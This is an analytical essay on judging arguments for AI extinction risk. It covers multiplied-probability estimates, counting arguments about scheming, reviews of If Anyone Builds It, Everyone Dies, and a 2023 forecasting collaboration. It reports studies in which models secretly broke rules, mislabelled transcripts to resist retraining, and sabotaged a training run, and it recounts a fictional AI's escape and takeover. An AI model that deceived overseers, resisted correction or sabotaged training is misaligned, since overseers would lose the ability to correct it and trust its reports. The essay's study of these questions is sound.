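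Bentham's Bulldog may be the clearest case. In his essay, he gave a 30% chance that people fail to align AI and a 70% chance that disaster follows. In the estimate that Harms criticised, he split each of these steps in two. For the first, he gave a 30% chance that ordinary training fails and a 30% chance that better methods then fail too, which makes 9%. For the second, he gave a 40% chance that nobody shuts the AI down after a near miss and an 80% chance that it can then defeat humanity, which makes 32%. The total fell from 6% to 2.6%, even though the second estimate covered the whole future instead of a decade and put the chance of building such AI at 90%. Combining that 90% with the essay's figures for the later steps would have given 19%. He may have had other reasons for the change, such as expecting more time for safety research. In his defence, he said that he had taken the earlier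 stages into account, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply.

Yudkowsky had also criticized the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that people frozen after death could be revived. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) replied that he had used conditional probabilities, as a footnote explained, and had wanted the answer to be high. He conceded that it is hard to imagine being surprised several times and to change one's mind accordingly. But he pointed out that two examples don't show that the method usually fails. Businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each step, which works better than guessing the total. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled that the best forecasters in a large prediction tournament had used the method all the time.

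Carlsmith replied to Soares that some arguments really do require many things to happen. One example is the prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterward, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you next New Year's Day. Stating this as one premise would only hide how unlikely it is. He thought the skill lay in splitting an argument into its separate uncertainties and making any common cause its own premise. In the safeguards example, that premise would be about whether the world is competent.

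Soares also suggested writing out the conditions for survival as a check. Humanity might need 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives a 22.5% chance of survival. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland similarly thought that asking how catastrophe might happen, instead of how humanity might reach lasting safety, led people to underestimate the risk.

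But this version is open to the same objection, as Carlsmith noticed. Humanity might survive with only ten years to prepare, so the three conditions are not all necessary. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, finds the same problem in a common argument for doom. The pessimist says that perhaps two dozen things will change when AI becomes too powerful to correct, and that people can't be ready for all of them at the first attempt. If they had an independent 90% chance of handling each change, they would handle all 24 only 8% of the time. The optimist asks whether this is the fallacy that pessimists complain about. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the reverse error, making an event look likely by listing many routes to it.

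Estimating the probability of the conclusion in several ways is more useful to an outsider than looking for the right number of premises, which can't remove these biases. The outsider can estimate it directly, then by multiplying the probabilities of the premises, and then by listing what survival would require. If the answers differ widely, the outsider's opinion of at least one premise is unstable, and that premise needs more thought than the arithmetic does.

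### Counting possible goals

The premise added to the commenter's argument at the start, that most of the values training could produce are unfriendly, has been at the centre of a dispute since 2024. Erhardt had already stated it openly in his answer to Chalmers. Part of his reconstruction, in which an AI's utility function represents what it wants, runs as follows:

- Most possible utility functions are hostile to human values.
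- If so, an unreliable process for picking one will most likely pick a hostile one.
- Developers will use gradient descent, which adjusts a network little by little to improve its score in training, and this is an unreliable way to give an AI a utility function.
- So developers will most likely give AI a hostile utility function.

He supported the first line by noting that resources are limited, so an AI that maximises one thing will compete with everyone who wants something else. The second line doesn't hold as written, because a process can be unreliable without being random. An archer who misses the bullseye nine times in ten still hits the target far more often than someone shooting in a random direction, even though almost every direction points away from it. To make the second line true, Erhardt needs to add that the process doesn't favour friendly goals, which is much harder to defend.

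In February 2024, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized this kind of reasoning in the essay "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom". They mainly disputed the claim that training is likely to produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. The argument for that claim is that many long-term goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, while few would make it want what its trainers want, so schemers should outnumber other models among those that do well in training.

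Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks don't work. For any set of training examples, vastly more functions fit those examples and give nonsense on new ones than fit both. If training picked among these functions at random, networks would memorise their examples and fail at everything else. They usually handle new examples well, so counting the possibilities can't be a good guide to what training produces.

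Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, answered that they had formalised a different argument from the one he relied on. He thought they should have counted the programs, or the settings of a network, that produce each behaviour, rather than the behaviours themselves. As a toy example, suppose a program is a string of ten binary digits. A simple rule that fits the training data takes up three digits and leaves seven free, so 2⁷ = 128 programs follow it. Memorising the data takes up all ten digits, so each way of memorising has one program. If there are 100 ways to memorise, the simple rule is one of 101 behaviours but accounts for 128 of the 228 programs, or 56%. With this way of counting, the argument correctly predicts that networks will often learn the simple rule.

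The reply works against the comparison with memorising, but it doesn't show that schemers are common. For that, Hubinger needs a further premise, that more programs produce scheming than honest good behaviour. He expected this because a schemer can have almost any simple goal and work out that it should behave well for now, while an honest model must have exactly the right goal. A critic can answer that the schemer also needs the machinery to work this out and to look for a chance to pursue its goal, which takes up digits too. Nobody has measured either quantity in a real network.

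One version of the case was therefore flawed, and another was badly explained. The short argument, that most possible goals are bad and so AI will probably have a bad one, is invalid without a premise about how training selects goals. The simplest premise that would repair it, that training selects them at random, is false. Belrose and Pope were right about this version, and it was not a straw man, since Erhardt had written it down in good faith as what defenders seemed to mean. Hubinger's version was the badly explained one. He had published his reasoning about simplicity in 2022, but short summaries of the case rarely included it. Once stated, his argument is valid enough to take seriously, though its key premise is unproven.

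The dispute did little to improve those summaries. "The basic case for doom", published a year and a half later, still supports its third step with the claim that only a tiny portion of possible aims would keep humans around if an AI pursued them to the limit, and it doesn't discuss at that point which aims training favours.

The behaviour of real models is hard to use as evidence, because a schemer and an honest model would both behave well most of the time. Bentham's Bulldog argued in 2025 that existing models were nice. Harms answered with counterexamples, including a version of GPT-4o that training on human approval had made sycophantic. The blogger then conceded that the models had been not so much nice as incapable of acting on their own. The agents of 2026 can act on their own, and their conduct over long tasks is more informative than how a chatbot behaves in conversation.

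Tests designed to catch scheming are even more informative. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, reported giving the model o3 chances to break rules secretly, for instance by hiding relevant information. It did so in about 13% of tests, but in only 0.4% after the researchers trained it to reason about rules against such behaviour. This counts against the idea that training picks goals at random, since the training changed the model's behaviour in the way the researchers intended. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which explained part of the drop, and a model that had learned to behave only when checked would have produced much the same result.

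## Comparing several statements of one argument: the reviews of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

A reader who reconstructs an argument may leave out its best premise. If the people who made the argument have published it more than once, an outsider can look for that premise in their other versions:

1. Collect versions by the same authors, ideally from different years or for different readers.
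2. List the premises of each.
3. Mark any premise that appears in one version but not in another.
4. Find out whether the authors still hold it, and whether they have put anything in its place.

If they still hold the premise and defend it well elsewhere, the version that omits it is badly explained. If they have given it up, the outsider needs to know whether the conclusion follows without it. The outsider can test this by removing the premise and everything that depends on it, then looking for the strongest conclusion that the rest still supports.

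Suppose the friend who opposed the late film used to say that the last train leaves at ten and no taxis run on Sundays, but now mentions only the train. Without the claim about taxis, it follows only that getting home would be expensive, not that everyone would be stranded.

Reviewers applied both tests, though not under these names, to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. Yudkowsky had been writing about AI risk for about twenty years, so reviewers had plenty of his earlier writing to compare the book with.

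### The book

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), published on the website Lawfare, summarises the book. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies eventually to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outthinks every human at almost every mental task. They argue that engineers "grow" AI through a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, so nobody understands the result. Training a system to succeed makes it act as though it wants things, but these may not be the things its trainers intended. In the same way, natural selection favoured people who survived and reproduced but left them craving ice cream. A superintelligence with strange aims would have little use for people and would easily defeat them. Three chapters tell the story of Sable, an AI that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Engineers would have to get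 a superintelligence's goals right at the first attempt, because nobody would survive a failure. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty to stop all work that could lead to superintelligence.

### The old case and the new one

In *More Was Possible*, a review for *Asterisk* magazine, Collier compared the book with Yudkowsky's older case for AI risk, written mostly between 2005 and 2008. Collier, who worries about superintelligence herself, disagreed with the older case but thought it made sense on its own terms. She found the book "significantly less coherent". In the older case, an AI that is good at AI research improves itself, then does even better research, until it outclasses all of humanity. This intelligence explosion would produce a fast takeoff, a rapid jump from AI below human ability to AI far above it.

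According to Collier, the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and never defends it. She thought it needed a defence, because AI has improved fairly predictably. Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, but it has spent years there. She also argued that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on fast takeoff later, when they write that humanity gets only one shot at aligning a superintelligence.

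The book gives the fact that engineers grow AI as a reason to expect alien goals. Collier also noticed that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write AI by hand. As she remembered it, his reason then was that an AI's values would change drastically while it improved itself.

Max Harms, the MIRI researcher who had rebutted Bentham's Bulldog, remembered it differently. In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (Harms, 2025), he wrote that the worry had always been that nobody knew how to write down the right values or design a process that would arrive at them. If he is right, the two versions share a premise and differ only in the reason for it. He also quoted a recent remark by Yudkowsky that the worry in the older writings was near misses, such as an AI that values love and fun but not music and freedom. Yudkowsky now thinks current methods are too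 crude to get that close.

| | Older writings | The book |
|---|---|---|
| How people build AI | They write it by hand | They grow it by training |
| Why its goals go wrong | Its values change as it improves itself (Collier), or nobody can specify good ones (Harms) | Training produces goals that nobody chose |
| How it gets ahead | An intelligence explosion | Several routes, with or without an explosion |
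| How many AIs matter | One | One or many |
| Conclusion | Extinction | Extinction |

If a conclusion stays the same after a complete change of technology, it may have a deeper basis than any particular technology, or its authors may have settled on it first and found reasons later. An outsider could ask Yudkowsky and Soares which way of building AI would have reassured them. If they say none would have, their chapter on training illustrates the argument without adding much support. Harms gave several reasons for including the chapter, such as showing that Yudkowsky and Soares know how current AI works and giving readers a familiar example. But he also thought that alignment is hard in large part because engineers don't know what goes on inside these systems.

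A reader who knows an argument's history can easily read an abandoned premise back into it. Collier, who knew the old version, may have done this with one premise. She wrote that the authors' proposals rest on the belief that the danger will come from a single AI, but Harms quoted a passage in which they say they could have told the story with thousands of AIs instead.

### Does the argument need a sudden jump?

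In the version of the review that Harms answered, Collier called an intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows". Harms tested this against a list of the book's main points written by another reviewer, Peter Wildeford. With the explosion deleted, the list still includes four claims that don't depend on how fast AI improves: AI will eventually surpass people, nobody knows how to give it reliable values, training it to be nice won't work, and almost any AI will want power.

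Yudkowsky had also told Collier, after seeing an earlier version of her review, that his arguments did not depend on fast takeoff. According to Harms, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story of Sable partly to show this, since Sable can't improve itself much until after it has defeated humanity.

Collier replied in a comment under Harms's post. She agreed that she had chosen the most extreme wording and that it was inaccurate, and the passage in her review now refers to fast takeoff instead. But she still thought the story required "a pretty radical discontinuity" between Sable and earlier AI. In the story, Sable's engineers leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight, and it works out how to improve its own skills and escape from its data centre. She asked why, if Sable is only a stronger version of existing AI, nothing people had learned from earlier systems would help contain it.

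Another commenter objected that Collier had some details wrong. In the story, engineers built Sable to think in a form that people can't read, so Sable didn't invent it, and earlier models had already thought about avoiding retraining. Collier accepted that she should have been more specific about the first point, but noted that Sable later invents another language that its overseers can't follow.

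Collier and Harms ended closer to agreement than they began. Collier wrote that the case was "maybe plausible" without a discontinuity, but that she couldn't see an argument that disaster was certain. Harms agreed that the book contains no such argument. He had read it as an explanation of why superintelligence would kill everyone and hadn't expected a proof, while Collier judged it by the certainty its title claims. Without the sudden jump, then, the danger is still serious but no longer certain. Harms spoke only for himself, and another commenter thought that Yudkowsky and Soares do regard the outcome as obvious, unless somebody learns something surprising.

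### Only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers need methods that work after, but they can test them only before. Harms compared this to deflecting an asteroid. However much people already knew about spacecraft, they would have only one chance, because a miss would kill everybody.

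This claim also holds without a fast takeoff. Even if AI improves slowly, some system will be the first that could defeat humanity, and nobody can learn from its failure. But we can't infer much about the chance of success from the number of tries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers get only one try, that they would have a 95% chance of failing with no practice, and that they first work on five generations of weaker AI. If each generation teaches them enough to cut the remaining chance of failure by a fifth, it falls to 31%, but if each cuts it by only a fiftieth, it falls to 86%.

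One of Harms's commenters quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who accused Yudkowsky of moving between two claims here. One is that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, which Christiano accepts. The other is that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier failures, which he rejects. Disaster is nearly certain only if something close to the second claim is true. Harms didn't defend that claim, and thought Yudkowsky would call current research insufficient rather than irrelevant.

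Fast takeoff would be one reason to expect that little of this learning will carry over. Harms mentioned another that doesn't require a jump in ability. An AI with no hope of taking over gains nothing by planning to, so the first one strong enough to succeed might also be the first to scheme seriously. Behaviour could then change abruptly even if abilities had grown smoothly. This would fill the gap in the argument, but Harms called it a hard call and did not rely on it. In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing on weaker AI to testing a Mars probe only on Earth. Engineers have landed probes on Mars after testing them on Earth, and have also lost several, so the comparison is better support for the claim that the task is difficult than for the claim that it will end in disaster.

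Some critics reject the idea of a single try altogether. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that AI will pass through a long middle range, in which it can resist control in some circumstances but can't conquer the world. They give Microsoft as an example of something already in that range, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't wipe out humanity. They argue that people could find and fix problems during this period, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The book's supplement answers a similar objection by comparing AI to enslaved dragons, which will roast their owners once they mature, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help.

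If there is never a single decisive system, the argument from one try fails. But Barnett and colleagues must then assume that people will be able to contain every failure along the way. One commenter doubted this because well-behaved AI would have to keep up with the rest. Another thought people might lose their last chance to intervene long before any obvious takeover, as more of the economy came to depend on AI.

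*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out the same gap. The reviewer, who had a background in social science and national security but had thought little about AI risk, asked why there would be no period in which AI might be able to kill everyone but might also lose, since even armies with a huge advantage sometimes lose. The reviewer could imagine two answers, that AI would improve too fast for the period to matter or that it would wait until it was sure of winning, but rejected the second because people often start wars too early. Commenters replied that an AI expecting to grow stronger has more reason to wait than most human leaders do. But an AI that expects its developers to replace it has a reason to hurry.

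Readers who know the subject well also seem to have trouble understanding the argument. The blogger Scott Alexander, who recommends the book, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that goes "from zero to scary too fast for anyone to notice". He had argued with them about this and still didn't understand why they expect it, so he could only refer his readers to another essay. By the standard of the Singularity Institute episode, his confusion is worse for the argument than a newcomer's, because he had already asked the people best placed to answer.

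### A thesis with and without its condition

Yudkowsky and Soares often state their thesis with a condition attached. Everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. The title has no such condition, and neither do many other statements of the thesis in the book. An AI safety researcher who once worked with them complained about this in a forum review. The researcher was sympathetic to the conditional thesis but could see only two ways to get from it to the title, each of which needs another premise:

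- Superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's, perhaps because it arrives very soon.
- The world will have changed by then, but the changes won't make enough difference. People might have had decades to prepare, or years of practice with powerful AI that often misbehaved, and would still fail.

The researcher thought that Yudkowsky and Soares believe the second premise, since they don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive, but say almost nothing to defend it. Harms also saw this difficulty, and he dismissed the defence that the book is only about today's techniques, because what matters is how good alignment methods will be when somebody builds a superintelligence.

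A reader can check for this kind of slide by marking each statement of a thesis as conditional or unconditional, then asking which version the evidence supports and which the recommendations depend on. Most of the book's evidence concerns current methods. The unconditional thesis would justify a worldwide ban almost by itself. With a weaker thesis, the authors would have to weigh the remaining risk against the drawbacks of a ban, though they might still win that argument. Collier said she would agree with a book claiming an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying, and the researcher thought the public should demand that developers show an extremely low probability of extinction.

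The same researcher called the first two parts of the book the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience, and would happily recommend it. Evidently, a reader can think an argument is well explained and still find its conclusion unproven.

### Kraus's three questions

Kraus found the prose persuasive too, but thought the conclusion depended on three questions that nobody has settled.

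Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment is hard by comparing it to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computer systems, in which small faults can be disastrous. Kraus answers that comparisons can mislead when a technology has no clear precedent. Nuclear weapons, for instance, developed from lethal explosives, whereas AI has so far developed mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants. Kraus also argues that natural selection is an imperfect model for training, because it had no engineer who could pause it, check its progress and make changes, and that near-future AI might help with alignment research before it is dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to find a solution by itself would already be too clever to trust, and that people couldn't tell a good solution from a bad one.

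Kraus questioned whether a hostile AI would win, pointing out that each obstacle Sable gets past suggests a defence. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could make it harder to start a pandemic, and cheap AI systems could watch for signs of plotting. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI systems to side with one another, but Kraus doubted that preventing this would require perfect alignment. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises had disagreed with him most over similar questions about whether people could contain the damage.

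Kraus also asked what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI. He found it implausible that, in the story, Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects AI of causing the plague. Events so far support him about testing, since developers were checking their models for sabotage and deception by the summer of 2026. However, a company that finds a problem may not act on it.

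### The charge that nothing could refute the case

Barnett and colleagues made a more general complaint. They founded Mechanize, which works on automating jobs with AI, and they begin their essay by saying that critics accuse them of destroying the world. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want would threaten Mechanize's business, but that doesn't make its founders' argument wrong.

Barnett and colleagues wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares don't set out their premises clearly or offer a theory that data could prove wrong. The book's supplement treats friendly chatbots as weak evidence about what AI wants, because developers trained them to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compared this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings in home-made biscuits plans to poison the office. The supplement also lists six kinds of misbehaviour as signs of "alien drives", including blackmail in experiments,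 cheating on coding tasks and the chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler. Barnett and colleagues replied that all of this behaviour is recognisably human.

The complaint is partly fair. By the rule for weighing evidence, anyone who counts the list as support for the theory must accept that good behaviour would have counted against it. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that AI has alien drives, and thinks misbehaviour like this has a 90% chance of appearing if it does and a 60% chance if it doesn't. Seeing the misbehaviour raises the reader's estimate to 60%, whereas a clean record would have lowered it to 20%.

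Yudkowsky and Soares can still discount some good behaviour. Their supplement page *Doesn’t the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?* explains that an AI can know which behaviour is harmful without caring about it, and that there are many ways to end up looking friendly. A chatbot's assurance that it means well is almost no evidence if a dangerous one would say the same. This reply works less well for an AI's conduct in situations its training didn't cover, especially if Yudkowsky and Soares cite bad conduct in such situations as evidence.

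Barnett and colleagues called the theory unfalsifiable, but they also wrote that it would "most naturally" predict that people catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. If the theory predicts this, it is falsifiable. Karnofsky was similarly inconsistent in 2012, when he called the institute's argument both wrong and too vague to rebut. A more careful criticism would be that the theory makes a prediction on one reading and none on another, and that its defenders have not said which reading they mean.

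One commenter answered that dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI is very capable, and that logical arguments can establish a risk without experiments. Logical arguments can do this only if their premises are true, and a premise about what training produces is a factual claim. Barnett and colleagues asked the book's authors to say what their theory implies about weaker systems, not to give an example of a hostile superintelligence.

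Another commenter thought the dispute over alien goals was beside the point. A superintelligent human would also be dangerous, because the rest of humanity doesn't share all of that person's preferences. Without the word "alien", the argument therefore still supports a high risk of disaster. It gives less support to the claim that everyone will die, since most people, however selfish, would rather not live in an empty world.

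### What readers from other fields took from the book

Huntington (2026), a physician in South Dakota, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* favourably for the journal *Family Medicine*. He compared the danger to climate change and nuclear war, and thought it relevant to family doctors and their patients. He easily restated the authors' view that a superintelligence would have goals different from ours and would replace human ideals instead of fulfilling them, so the book got its conclusion across to at least one reader from a distant field. His agreement is weaker evidence that the premises are true, because a doctor is no better placed to check them than most people.

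The semi-outsider reviewer enjoyed the book but found the argument hard to extract, because it was never clear how literally to take the analogies. In one analogy, the book says that people evolved a taste for energy-rich food and then invented sucralose, a sweetener that defeats the purpose of that taste because it has no calories. The reviewer pointed out that in a rich country, where overeating harms health and fertility, sucralose may help people survive and reproduce.

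The reviewer also couldn't find any argument for why an AI would want to survive. Defenders have made one for years, using the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, and Wildeford's summary of the book includes it. On this point the writing was at fault, because a careful reader looked for a premise that the authors hold and could defend, and couldn't find it.

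It is harder to say the same of the reviewer's doubt about boundless goals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many goals would probably have at least one that it could always satisfy a little better with more resources. The reviewer did find this argument, and answered that people with several goals rarely pursue one without limit. They would like to kill the mosquitoes in their garden, but don't spray because that would also kill the butterflies. A commenter replied that the mosquitoes survive only because they aren't much of a nuisance, which is not a position people should want to be in. The reply shows that mixed motives offer poor protection, but not that a powerful AI's motives would lead it to kill everyone.

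The reviewer finished the book unsure about the risk of extinction, but more worried than before. They put at least a 10% chance on something very bad, such as the death or severe suffering of more than half of humanity, and would have pressed a button to pause AI if it had no side effects.

### New evidence for a premise

*Book Review* (Miller, 2025), published in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, also faulted the presentation. Miller thought jokey remarks, such as calling a nuclear holocaust "a bad day", would put off the officials the authors hoped to persuade. But the book's conclusion requires several claims to all be true, and his main objection was that the authors had failed to establish one of them, that a capable AI must come to want things.

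They defend this in a chapter of about 2,500 words, using the example of a robotaxi. A car that has memorised one route in Toronto is useless in Los Angeles. A better system would map whatever city it is in, and they argue that it must want to reach its destination to do that well. Miller answered that the car might find its way round a closed road simply because of how it processes its inputs, just as a chess program defends its queen. If the car has no real wants, it has no reason to resist being switched off, and the later steps of the argument fail.

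Miller may have removed a stronger premise than the authors use. Kraus quotes them saying they will describe a chess program as "wanting" to win, so they need only behaviour that steers towards a result, whatever produces it. But they still have to show that the steering would persist from one task to the next and that the system would protect it from change. Grace had found the same gap between weak and strong senses of "goal-directed".

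When Miller reposted his review in 2026, he added that a recent Anthropic report, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026; listed under July on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*), had made him think the premise more likely. In the experiment he described, the researchers gave AI models 18 transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction, for example to help with mass surveillance. Each model had to say whether the AI had followed its instructions, and the correct answer was always "non-compliant". In one condition, the researchers told the model that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train future AI not to behave as the AI in them had. In another, they said the same of transcripts labelled "compliant".

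Miller's short account was right about the main result but left out or blurred several details.

| Miller's account | What Lynch and colleagues reported |
|---|---|
| Models gave positive judgements about 74% of the time | The figure is for one model, Claude Opus 4.8, and those judgements were false |
| With the consequences reversed, this fell to 3% | Also Opus 4.8; for Claude Mythos Preview the fall was from 86% to 17% |
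| "The models" did this | Five Claude models gave false labels 62–86% of the time in the first condition, but four models from other companies did so only 1–14% of the time |
| A negative judgement meant that the transcript's author would be "punished" | Developers would train future models not to refuse |

The researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so the difference between companies may not hold for other subjects. The results also depended on the wording of the question. Some models reasoned that an AI that refuses a harmful order is complying with a higher instruction, and when the researchers ruled out that interpretation, Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92% of the time. But ambiguity doesn't explain all the false labels. When the researchers restored the looser wording and let the models decline to answer, Opus 4.8 still gave a false label 17%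 of the time, and almost never did so when the consequences were reversed.

Miller concluded that these models were guided by the consequences they expected, which was "not yet a goal" but a gesture toward one. The original report supports him slightly more strongly than he realised. In some of its reasoning, Opus 4.8 objected that an honest label would mean "manipulating my own development", which is close to the resistance to modification he had said the authors needed to show.

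But the models were defending their refusal to help with surveillance or to distress other AI systems, and many people would share those values. The experiment therefore supports the premise that AI will want things, but gives little support to the next premise, that those wants will be alien. Barnett and colleagues could fairly call these drives human. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the models misled the people relying on them, which is a problem whatever the motive.

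The report is also relevant to Barnett and colleagues' remark that people rarely catch AI plotting. In 11 of 20 attempts at a simulated research project, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a training run that it objected to. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, and the model often suspected it was being tested, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

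All this appeared ten months after the book, so it can't show that the chapter on wanting was well argued. Miller had said only that the book had not established its premise, so he could find that premise more likely in 2026 without retracting anything he wrote about the chapter.

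## Restating the other side's argument to its satisfaction

Collier and Miller are careful readers, yet each may have rejected something that Yudkowsky and Soares did not say. Critics can guard against this by restating an argument before attacking it and asking its proponents whether the restatement is right. If they accept it and the critic still rejects the argument, misunderstanding is probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

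Take the friend who said, "We can't go, it's Sunday." If a listener asks whether the friend thinks it is wrong to go out on a Sunday, the friend will explain that the trains stop early. The listener can then restate the worry as being stranded after ten with no other way home. Once the friend agrees that this is the worry, the listener can mention the night bus. The failed first restatement showed that the argument had been badly explained, and agreeing on the second made it easy to see that the premise about having no other way home was false.

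If several defenders correct the restatement in ways that contradict one another, their argument is underspecified.

### Passing for a believer

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a formal version of this test in a post for Econlib (2011). Another economist, Paul Krugman, had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think but that conservatives can't do the reverse. Caplan doubted this and suggested testing it. His Ideological Turing Test replaces the Turing Test's computer trying to pass for a human with a person trying to pass for a believer in a view they reject. Caplan, a libertarian, would join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. A perfect impostor should get about a sixth of the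 votes, the share expected if readers guessed at random.

Caplan thought the results would also be evidence about the views themselves. He wrote that a position is less likely to be right if people can explain it correctly and still disagree with it, and more likely to be right if learning to explain it leads almost automatically to agreement. He called this an imperfect criterion, especially for very unusual views. It also requires knowing whether people who come to understand the position usually agree with it, so one critic who passes the test and still disagrees is weak evidence against the position.

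One of Caplan's readers suggested that minorities have an advantage because they pick up the majority's views without trying. If so, people who worry about AI should find the test easier than sceptics do. They hear the ordinary view of technology every day, but a sceptic may never have met anyone who expects AI to kill everybody.

People can also fail an ideological Turing test for reasons unrelated to understanding. Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, tried it by writing liberal arguments on his blog. He reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) that more readers thought he had failed than passed. But they knew his real views and were on their guard, and he had used little aggressive rhetoric. It is enough for defenders of the AI risk case to confirm that a critic has the premises right and knows how they are supposed to lead to the conclusion,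 even if the critic doesn't sound like Yudkowsky.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended something closer to this in his 2013 book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*. He credited the idea to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, and it is now known as Rapoport's rules:

1. Restate the other person's position so well that they wish they had put it that way themselves.
2. List the points on which you agree, especially any that most people would dispute.
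3. Say what you have learned from them.
4. Only then criticise.

The second and third rules make the other person more willing to listen. The first is the main check for misunderstanding, but it also lets someone who dislikes the coming criticism block it by repeatedly saying "that's not quite it". A critic can reduce this problem by showing the restatement to several defenders and asking each to identify the line that is wrong and supply a better one.

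### Improving an argument instead

A critic who follows Dennett's first rule too eagerly may improve the argument as well as restate it. Replacing an opponent's argument with the best one available is called steelmanning, the opposite of attacking a straw man. Many people recommend it, but Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued in a 2022 essay that it is a useful skill for a few purposes and a poor standard for most arguments. He thought people should usually try to pass each other's Ideological Turing Tests and look for cruxes.

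The reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* show how steelmanning can go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares claim much more than Collier's thesis that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high. A reader who accepted Collier's thesis as the best version of the book's and stopped there would learn nothing about whether Yudkowsky and Soares have good reasons for their stronger claim.

Steelmanning is a bad way to tell a flawed argument from a badly explained one, because an outsider who supplies better premises can't know whether the authors held them. It is still the right tool for an outsider who only wants to know whether AI is dangerous, because then the best argument for the conclusion matters, whoever thought of it.

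A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main issue. Two people who disagree can each list their cruxes and look for one they share. In the dispute over the late film, the night bus is a shared crux if the friend would come after learning that it runs, and the others would stay home after learning that it doesn't. They can then settle the dispute by checking the timetable. Looking for cruxes also tests understanding, because people who have misread an argument tend to ask for evidence that its defenders consider irrelevant.

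### The collaboration of 2023

The largest trial of these methods on AI risk grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. AI experts and superforecasters worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the case for worrying. Scott Alexander wrote that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions might not be enough.

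*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's attempt to find out through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to discover why and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The institute published the full account in March 2024, and a peer-reviewed version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

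The researchers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two subject experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and others who researched different topics but knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them. The researchers wanted people who could present the worried view clearly, and expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

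The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The sceptics began with background reading, including a series of essays by Karnofsky, by then one of the best-known advocates of the case he had rejected in 2012. Most of the sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from organisations such as Google DeepMind. Both groups argued on a private forum, where moderators stepped in if a discussion turned hostile. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes.

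| | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Lowest and highest forecasts, after | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

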